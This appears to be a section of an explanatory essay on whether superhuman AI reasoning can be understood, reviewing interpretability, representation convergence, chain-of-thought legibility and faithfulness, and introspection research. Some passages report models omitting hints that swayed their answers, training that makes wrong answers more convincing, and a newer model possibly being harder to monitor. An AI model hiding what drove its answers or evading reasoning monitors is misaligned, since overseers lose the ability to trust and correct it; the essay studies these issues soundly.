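The cases in this section probably make AI's results look more understandable than they usually are. Mathematicians write about the proofs they can follow, and famous problems attract readers that an ordinary lemma would not. Fame can also draw attention to an unreadable proof, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but an obscure one would go unread. In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt. If each needed nine mathematicians, as the unit distance proof did, they would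 take about 3,400 readers, unless the same people read many of them. As of mid-November, according to Torres, nobody had run the strictest automatic checks on many of the results.

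## Do more capable models use concepts that people share?

Experts quickly understood an AI system's proof because it used ideas they already had, such as number systems and polynomials. A superintelligence might instead reason with concepts that nobody has a word for, and its explanations would then be hard to follow even if they were well written. How likely this is depends partly on whether the concepts in neural networks become more or less like human ones as the networks improve.

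### Finding concepts in a network

A network usually stores a concept as a pattern across many neurons because, according to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), it has more concepts to store than neurons. Each neuron takes part in many patterns, so watching one neuron reveals little. Researchers separate these patterns by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activity from a long list of components while using only a few at a time. People can often name these components, which researchers call features.

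*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, applied this method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text in several languages. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that interpretable features appear consistently in different families of language models.

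This kind of evidence favours familiar concepts, because people name the features they recognise. A feature that nobody can name might be noise, or it might represent a concept that people lack. Rare concepts are also easy to miss, because the less often a concept comes up, the longer the list of features needed to find it.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a pioneer of this research, has a conjecture about how the clarity of a model's concepts changes as the model improves. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah replied that the description was pretty accurate.

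Very simple models are easy to understand. If a formula predicts house prices by multiplying the floor area by one number and the age by another, anyone can see what each number does. Somewhat larger models are confusing. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. More powerful models can express the real concepts and become clearer again. Olah expected this trend to continue until models were about as capable as people. Beyond that point, their concepts would still be crisp but become "increasingly alien".

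On this account, a model's concepts are muddled when it has too little capacity for its task, whatever its size. The one-layer network that added numbers by rotation fits this explanation, because it was tiny but had plenty of capacity for the one task it had to learn.

Olah's evidence that clarity improves again came from image recognition, where he found InceptionV1, a network from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether the improvement had continued. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit in a network and nine that barely did, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

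The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. When the examples were real photographs, people scored about 80% on every network, but they scored much lower when the two new images were less extreme. None of the other networks was easier to interpret than the oldest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest designs were harder.

So the step from AlexNet to InceptionV1 may have been a real improvement, but larger networks and more training data brought no further improvement. The test has a weakness, however, because it examined units one at a time. A network could have very clear concepts but spread each one across hundreds of units that are hard to interpret individually.

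*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examines more recent vision models and reaches a similar conclusion about capability. It suggests that models are easier for people to understand when they organise their features around the same broad categories as people do, such as kinds of animal. Matching human judgements of fine visual detail matters less. The study found no significant link between how interpretable a model was and whether it relied on the parts of an image that people look at.

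There is less evidence about what happens beyond human level. When asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that Go players don't have, and hoped that people could still learn them with effort. He expected concepts beyond the human level to be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, but to "take more and more effort to understand". The chess network is consistent with this, since its deeper layers matched human concepts less well than its early ones. Hubinger thought that clarity might not fall at all if people had AI systems to help them.

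Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who later reviewed evhub's post, pointed out that a model can use simple concepts that are hard to find in it. Human brains contain concepts that every human understands, yet neuroscientists can't identify them from the brain's wiring. Filan also noted that nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside Go programs. Since then, researchers have found ideas inside AlphaZero and taught them to chess grandmasters, so learning from a program's internals is possible at least in chess.

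### Would any good learner find the same concepts?

John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, has proposed a reason to expect AI systems to share our concepts. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A tree has a huge number of atoms, but only a few facts about it affect someone across the park, such as where it stands, how tall it is and whether it has leaves. A mind that wants to predict what happens in the park does best to keep those facts and ignore the rest, which will give it something like the concept of a tree. Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world determines such summaries, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of other minds would learn them too.

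The argument is convincing for trees, but less so where small details have distant effects. For example, changing one letter in a gene can deform red blood cells and cause illness. Doctors had to group patients by symptoms until they could read genes, which gave them further categories. A superintelligence that could track many more such details might find our categories correct but too coarse, and add thousands of its own.

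Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the related claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks get better, they represent the world in more similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They argue that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares pictures and text to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners there can see of real things.

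"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why more capable models may come to represent the world in similar ways. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer ways to do them all well. A larger network is more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, which leaves even fewer possibilities.

They also show mathematically how pictures and text could lead to the same result. Many networks learn to treat two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For two things *a* and *b*, the similarity is

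*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))].

Suppose sledges and snow each appear in 1% of scenes, and appear together in 0.5%. By chance they would appear together in only 0.01%, so they do so 50 times as often as chance predicts, and *K* is log 50. If every scene has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two scenes share either, a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences will both arrive at log 50.

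Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to photograph. But the idea works surprisingly well for colours. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people see them, and counting which colours occur together in images gives roughly the same arrangement.

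### How alike are the models?

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. They might take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures that a vision model places nearest to it, and the ten other captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. Then they count how many of those ten captions belong to the ten pictures.

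In the comparison by Huh and colleagues, more capable language models matched vision models better, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that on average 1.6 neighbours out of ten matched. By chance, about 0.1 out of ten would match, so the networks clearly have something in common. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that could do more tasks were more alike.

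Several studies in 2026 re-examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures automatically give larger networks higher scores. A network with longer lists of numbers looks more similar to any other network by chance, and a deeper one has more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and counted only similarity above the resulting scores. The correlation between similarity and a language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure that compares all the distances at once, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

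In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used more pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, so two networks can agree simply because there is nothing closer. Among 15 million, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The agreement score for one such pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Among recent language models, those better at reasoning no longer matched vision models more closely.

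Other researchers think these studies disagree mainly because they set different standards. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the items in each network's representation with the shortest possible set of links. More capable networks shared more of these links, which suggested that they agreed about the overall layout as well as about neighbours. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links just joined an item to its nearest neighbour. They also pointed out that sharing ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than sharing ten out of 1,024, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported. They consider it an open question whether networks are converging on the same overall layout.

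*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it too notes that the measures are inconsistent. It seems that networks share broad categories, but that nobody has shown that vision and language models share much fine structure.

Similar representations also don't guarantee similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Their representations were most alike when the models were processing a problem, before they reached a decision, and were more alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. So some of the similarity must come from how engineers build the networks rather than from what the networks learn about the world.

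Philosophers have objected to the reference to Plato. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks represent things in similar ways, but argues that reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models.

The more important gap for human understanding is that all of these scores compare machines with machines. Superintelligent systems could have nearly identical concepts that no human shared. The colour results do involve people, but language models learn from what people write, so it isn't surprising that they pick up everyday human concepts. That is little evidence of what concepts a system would form after it had learned everything it could from us. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make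 AI human-like, which could produce convergence even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Better vision, different cues

For years, the vision models that recognised objects best also best predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to a picture. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this has changed. On one benchmark, predictions improved until models reached about 70% accuracy on a standard test of object recognition, and then got worse. A 2023 model that was better than humans on a related test predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small model from 2019.

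Researchers asked people to mark the parts of an image that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that neural networks relied on. The closest network accounted for about half of the variation in what people marked. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

The decline may not be general. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that, averaged over eight benchmarks, more accurate networks still matched the brain better, though the gains were smaller among the most accurate. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reported that scale makes networks more like people in some of their behaviour and less like them in other ways.

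Networks can also improve without becoming less like people. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting the activity of the monkeys' neurons. But the researchers don't expect more data from the internet to produce this result by itself.

A strategy that differs from people's can still be easy to understand. Suppose a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a cue people wouldn't have used. Anybody can understand the strategy once a researcher has pointed out the watermark, because people already have that concept.

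### Strange intelligence

Some cues are harder for people to grasp. Researchers can make a network confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle by changing the image's pixels too slightly for anyone to see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures in this way, labelled each one as whatever the network mistook it for, and trained a new network on them. Every label looked wrong to people, yet the new network learned to recognise ordinary pictures quite well. The invisible changes must therefore contain real information about what things look like, although many had taken such mistakes as proof that networks don't understand what they see.

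In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use this case to argue that networks reason in an alien but consistent way. They call an intelligence familiar if it thinks as we do and strange if it doesn't. They consider a dog more familiar than an octopus, and AI the strangest intelligence so far, because its structure and history differ from any animal's. They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, so they consider a brilliant system with gaps much more likely than one that beats us at nearly everything.

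Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no single scale of intelligence, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them. This is a problem for Olah's curve, which depends on there being a point at which a model reaches human level. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a system could have alien concepts in protein chemistry, crisp human ones in law, and muddled ones about loading a dishwasher. People would have to judge separately for each subject how clear its concepts were.

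Strangeness makes understanding harder but not impossible. People can't see the tiny changes in Ilyas's pictures, but a computer can exaggerate them. It's harder to say whether the exaggerated pattern would mean anything to a person or would just look like speckles, even though it indicates a poodle.

### New words and patient teachers

When people need a concept often, they usually invent a word for it. In 2025 Been Kim of Google DeepMind, John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos proposed doing the same for concepts in language models, since existing words may not fit them. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add an invented word with a new list, and adjust only that list until the word has the intended effect. In their first experiments, one invented word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

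Later that year Hewitt, Kim and colleagues taught models invented words for other concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, and asked the models what the words meant. Because a model's reports about itself can be wrong, they checked each definition by putting it in the instructions in place of the invented word and measuring whether it had the same effect. Some of the synonyms that models gave seemed to people to have nothing to do with the concept, yet changed a model's behaviour in the same way as the invented word.

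Those synonyms show that a word can mean something different to a model than to its users. But the researchers chose the concepts and found examples of them to train on. Nobody could prepare examples of a concept that no human has, so researchers would first have to find it inside the model or have the model produce the examples.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also suggested in 2025 that models should teach people through conversation. The model would keep track of what its student knows and has misunderstood, and choose the next example accordingly. The researchers hoped this would help people learn superhuman concepts. They accepted that a conversation would give a less complete picture of the model than a full inspection, and that it wouldn't suit a model that might be deceiving its student. This is still a proposal. The AlphaZero study is the closest thing to a test, but the grandmasters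 in it learned from examples without conversation.

### What makes a concept learnable?

To learn a concept from a machine, people need some way to identify the concept. This is possible if the concept corresponds to a feature or direction in the network, or if the machine can sort examples by it. If a decision depends on many small influences that never occur together again, there may be no concept to learn.

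The concept must also be divisible into parts that a person can hold in mind. A superhuman concept built from several layers of familiar ideas would take time to learn, as calculus does. People might never understand one that depended on 50 variables all interacting at once, even if the machine had a single word for it.

The number of new concepts matters too. Someone who learned ten a day would need about 270 years to learn a million. People would only have to learn the ones relevant to a given decision, but each of those might depend on others.

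Students also need to find out when they have misapplied a concept. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can learn largely by guessing and being corrected, and some can't say which features they go by. A person might learn a machine's concept this way and become good at predicting when the machine would apply it. To follow the machine's reasons, they would also have to know what the concept implies and rules out, as Kanzi had to learn that a red thing can't be green.

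## Do more capable models explain their reasoning better?

People could learn a machine's unfamiliar concepts more easily from a good teacher, and there is a simple argument that a superintelligence would be an excellent one. To explain a conclusion well, a teacher has to know why they reached it and what the student already understands. A more capable mind should know both better, so it should explain itself better.

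But being able to explain something clearly is different from explaining it accurately, and from being willing to explain it at all. Suppose a mechanic says your car needs a new gearbox. They may not know how to put the reason in terms you understand. They may give you a clear explanation that is wrong, because they went by the sound of the engine and thought of the reasons afterwards. Or they may be recommending the gearbox because the garage earns more from gearboxes than from oil changes, and choose not to tell you. A cleverer mechanic would probably explain things more clearly, and might know their own reasons better, but wouldn't necessarily be more candid.

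Even the claim about judging an audience is doubtful for present models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same series on three tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most pairings on the third. So training a model to reason doesn't automatically make it better at guessing what a reader knows.

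### Denser prose

Most of the evidence about how models explain themselves comes from the chain of thought. Legibility is how easily a person can follow it, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer.

Some recent models write reasoning that is harder to read than their predecessors'. Claude Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained when it appeared in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, describes its reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

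Users have noticed something similar in the writing of coding agents, a style they call "Claudish". For example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, who built a Claudish-to-English translator, says that many of these expressions already existed in one technical field or another. Claude combines the vocabulary of more fields than any one person is likely to know. People who spend their days with coding agents learn to read the style, and Deng has caught himself using it. Readers can overcome this kind of difficulty with practice or a dictionary.

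Knowing what each word means isn't always enough to understand a model's reasoning. The evaluation group METR found the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces these lines and describes a 2025 study by Jose, in which models did considerably worse when such passages were removed from their reasoning. So the passages may help the model even though people can't make sense of them.

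Sullivan and Koller explain how training could produce such text. In one kind of training, a model learns to imitate worked examples, including their reasoning. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks only the final answer and rewards the model if it is right, so the reasoning can be in any language or in no language at all.

To make this precise, they define a model's language drift as the average value of

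log [*P*(*w*) / *π*(*w*)]

over the texts *w* that people would write in reply to a prompt. *P*(*w*) is the probability that a person would write *w*, and *π*(*w*) is the probability that the model would. If the model gives every such text half the probability that a person would, its drift is log 2. Sullivan and Koller prove that imitation sets a finite limit on the drift, because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples. Rewards for right answers set no limit. But this shows only what the training allows. A model could go on writing plain English, since nothing in the training rewards it for stopping.

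Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, comparing imitation with reinforcement learning. To test how easy the reasoning was to follow, they showed other models the beginning of each chain of thought, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer. Two of the three models could hardly solve any of the problems at first. One of these, from the Llama family, went from about 8% right to 23% with reinforcement learning. The reasoning of both was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even between versions with similar scores. The third model could already solve about 61% of the problems, and its reasoning was about equally easy to follow with either method. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when it has to discover a way of solving problems that is new to it.

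This would make a superintelligence harder to understand, because it would have to discover a great deal. The researchers also trained several copies of each model separately. For the two models whose language had drifted, copies trained by reinforcement learning followed one another's reasoning less well than copies trained by imitation did. So people may not be able to rely on a separately trained copy of a model to translate its reasoning. However, these models were very small, and the readers were other models rather than people.

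A chain of thought is also more like a mathematician's rough notes than a lecture. The notes can be unreadable to anyone else even if the mathematician is a superb lecturer. To find out whether capable models can explain things, researchers need to look at how well readers understand what the models write for them.

### Helping a weaker reader

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried to train models to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. A strong model wrote solutions, some deliberately wrong, and a weaker model learned to reject the wrong ones. They measured legibility by how well the weaker model did this. The set-up resembles an interactive proof, but it relies on training rather than a mathematical guarantee.

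Training a model on which answers people prefer is simpler, but Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in the same year that it can make the model's wrong answers more convincing. People reward answers that look right to them, so a model can earn more reward by being right more often or by making mistakes that are harder to notice.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, have since tested how much the reasoning of newer models helps weaker ones. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They gave a much weaker model progressively longer portions of each chain, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded when it got the right answer. Reasoning scored well if it helped the weaker model throughout, not just at the end,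 where the answer usually appears.

More accurate models tended to help the weaker model less. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its helpfulness was −0.39, and controlling for length barely changed it. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in helpfulness. It wrote concisely and rarely repeated itself, but it may have skipped steps that the weaker model needed.

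This tendency has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate of the 12 models and the most helpful, and DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate and the third most helpful. Both wrote at length, often repeating themselves and changing direction. So a capable model can write reasoning that a weaker one can use, but capability alone doesn't ensure this, and training may not encourage it. Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of open-source reward models, the programs that grade a model's output during training, were only weakly related to how much the reasoning helped weaker readers.

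Nobody had asked these models to write for a beginner. A model that skips steps in its own working might include them if asked, as a good lecturer does. The argument about capable minds is about explanations written for a beginner, so these studies test it only indirectly.

### What the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can be easy to read and still omit what produced the answer. To test for this, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably made the difference, so they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

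In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The explanations that omitted the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it. Rewarding the models for right answers made their explanations somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

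*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The rate at which they mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with people.

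The newer DeepSeek model's rate is much higher than the 39% the Anthropic study found for DeepSeek-R1, but some of the difference may come from the studies' different methods of judging explanations. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that faithfulness varies widely between models and doesn't simply rise or fall with their ability.

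It also depends on whether people read the chain of thought or only the short answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, so someone who read only the answer would have missed it. The model did the reverse in only 0.5% of cases, and in 11.8% it didn't mention the hint at all. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, since answers are supposed to be short and the user hadn't asked about hints.

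*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought might also be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a student hears that the professor favours B, looks at B again and finds a good argument for it. If the argument convinced the student, giving it without mentioning the professor is incomplete but not false. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer would care mostly about the argument, but they would need to know about the professor to predict what the student would do next time, when the professor was wrong.

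Even an honest and complete chain of thought may not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance by stopping a model just before the step and having it finish the problem 50 times, then doing the same just after. In one geometry problem, 26 of the 50 attempts from before a step reached the model's original answer, compared with 47 of the 50 from after it, so the step raised the chance from 52% to 94%. In that step, the model considered whether it had put a point in the wrong place and found that it had. An earlier step, in which it considered in almost the same words whether it had misread the problem, made no difference.

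Language models that read the text picked out the important steps better than chance, but far less well than they could have with perfect information. A model trained for this task did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but still did poorly on correct ones. People might do better, but they would face the same difficulty because the two doubts look alike in the text.

In 25% of the smallest model's solutions in the same study, the model was more likely than not to get the right answer at every stage, starting from the first step. For a model almost five times as large, the figure was 39%. When the smallest model reasoned at length on a similar set of problems, the figure rose from 24% to 61%. These results show that a better model's success depends less often on any particular step, so it may not be possible to say which step led to the answer. Du and colleagues take them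 to mean that better models have effectively solved more of the problems before they start writing. But a model can be likely to succeed from the start and still need to work through the steps, just as someone who always solves quadratic equations with the formula still has to do the working.

On the hardest competition problems, nearly every solution contained at least one step that mattered. But problems that are hard for people might be routine for a superintelligence, which could then solve them without writing down anything informative.

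Some models seem able to find faults in their own reasoning that they don't mention while reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined models' mathematics solutions that contained a plainly illogical step the model hadn't acknowledged. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged such a step in all 13 of its faulty solutions, while the weaker Qwen 72B did so in 3 out of 10. The study suggests that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, so it may just flag solutions too readily.

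Developers can catch problems by reading a model's reasoning only if that reasoning remains candid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor than its predecessors.

### Can a model look inward?

Even a willing and articulate model needs some access to its own workings to explain its reasoning accurately. Claude's account of carrying the 1 seems to have been wrong because Claude lacked that access.

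Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's patterns of activity for 50 words, then added one of these patterns, such as the one for "bread", to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an "injected thought". The model succeeded only if it said yes before the word appeared in its answer and then named the right concept. If the word had appeared first, the model could have inferred the injection from its own answer.

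Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Adding the patterns didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just more inclined to agree. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best overall. This is some evidence that self-knowledge improves with ability, but the two were only loosely related among the other models. Opus 4.1 also tended to add colourful details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey warns it may have made up.

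Later studies suggest that models detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

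*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar result for Google's Gemma 3. The researchers suspected that in learning to refuse requests, the model had also learned to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activity linked to refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model both noticed the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Versions trained only to predict text lacked this ability, which appeared after developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. So how well a model reports on itself depends on what its developers have taught it to say about itself as well as on how capable it is.

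Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these experiments show introspection. A model that detected only that something was odd would also pass the test, because an injected concept was the only odd thing in it. So they added a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had done well on the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. They may have detected that something was odd without being able to identify the cause.

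Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models had learned to predict labels based on their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well, so the models could have done so without introspecting. The researchers couldn't run their three-way test on the version of Claude that had done best on the original test, and they don't claim that models can't introspect. But their test does show that success on the original is weaker evidence of introspection than it seemed.

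Even if the optimistic reading is right, noticing the concept of bread is much simpler than knowing why one drug was recommended over another. A recommendation may depend on thousands of patterns across many layers, and no study here asked a model to trace how it reached one. People aren't good at this either. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour, so a machine wouldn't need perfect self-knowledge to explain itself as accurately as a person does.

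Mythos 5 expressed unusual scepticism about its own reports. According to Anthropic, its answers in interviews about its circumstances repeatedly included requests that the company check those reports against evidence of its internal states. This is sensible advice whether or not it came from introspection. It also means that a better explanation may have to come partly from interpretability researchers.

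### The price of clarity

Developers could insist that a system reason in ways people can follow, but Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, describes the drawbacks of this in *Limits to Legibility*. In his example, people can read AlphaGo's search through possible continuations because it is a sequence of board positions. But they can't read the most important part of its reasoning, its neural network's judgement of a position, which is more like a feeling based on a huge number of games.

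Kulveit thinks that in people, too, one process reaches conclusions and another produces justifications for them. You can sometimes tell that a justification wasn't the real reason because you don't change your mind when somebody refutes it. If people demanded reasons for AlphaGo's moves, a programmer could have it pick out a few continuations that matched the network's evaluation. These might be convincing, but they would only superficially explain why it made the move.

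Demanding reasons can also lead to worse decisions. A Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player. Someone with a sound intuition may offer a weak argument for it because others expect an argument, then drop the intuition when those people refute the argument. Kulveit recommends instead saying what the judgement is based on. For example, someone who doubts that a productivity system will suit a friend might say that they have met about a hundred similar people on courses, and that such hunches have been right more than half the time.

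This is good advice for people, but it gives the listener a reason to trust the judgement without explaining it. Judgements like AlphaGo's may also be less opaque than Kulveit suggests, since researchers later extracted some of AlphaZero's ideas and taught them to grandmasters. And a player who explains each move after making it doesn't have to play worse. Play suffers when the demand for reasons limits which moves the player can choose.

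In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers found that an early version of their reasoning model switched between English and Chinese, so they added a penalty for mixing languages. This made the model's reasoning more readable, but the model performed worse.

Sullivan and Koller argue that such a cost is unavoidable. They prove that whatever limit developers place on language drift, a model with a looser limit could earn a higher reward. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Take a question that people answer without any working, and suppose 10% of them get it right. A model that gets it right 99% of the time has a drift of

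0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) ≈ 3.8.

If a model gets the question right 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 5.9, and the drift grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. Its language hasn't changed, so the drift comes only from giving the right answer more often than people do.

Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model's reasoning stayed human while its answers improved, it would have to write people's mistaken arguments and then give right answers, so its words would no longer mean what they normally mean. But the model could instead write a good argument in plain English that people rarely think of. Hardly anyone asked to factor 8,051 writes "90² − 7²", so a model that always did so would have drifted far from what people write, but its reasoning would still be perfectly clear. The theorem shows that a model has to become unlike people to beat them, but it doesn't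 show that people couldn't follow its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested this part of their theory by experiment.

Rost (2026) makes a similar claim about superintelligence in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost asks whether a superintelligent system could legitimately hold a limited role in government, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. On one influential view, a government must justify its power with reasons that citizens can follow. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't inspect from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access to it. COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, is an example of the first. It is a simple statistical model, but its developer kept the details secret.

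Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be of the second kind. If the system's advantage comes from "cognitive operations humans cannot perform", making it reason only in ways people could understand would remove that advantage. A diligent citizen can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, even if it is difficult, because judge and citizen have the same kind of mind.

The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the premise need not be true of a superintelligent system. A system that was only faster than people would already reason in steps they could take, so a rule requiring such steps would hardly limit it.

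Requiring a system to reason in a particular way is also much stricter than requiring it to be able to justify its conclusions. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture could have searched in any way, since mathematicians only needed a proof they could follow. A government could likewise let a system search in any way, but act only on proposals that came with reasons people could assess. Those reasons might not be the ones that led the system to the proposal, which might matter for a budget even though it doesn't matter for a proof.

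Rost also considers judging the system by its results instead of its reasons, much as Kulveit suggests judging an intuition by its record. Citizens already judge central banks partly by whether inflation stays near its target. But judging by results requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise, and a system that reorganised a country's whole economy would leave nothing similar to compare it with. If living standards then rose by 3% a year, people could not tell whether another plan would have achieved 5% unless they could follow the system's reasons for rejecting it.
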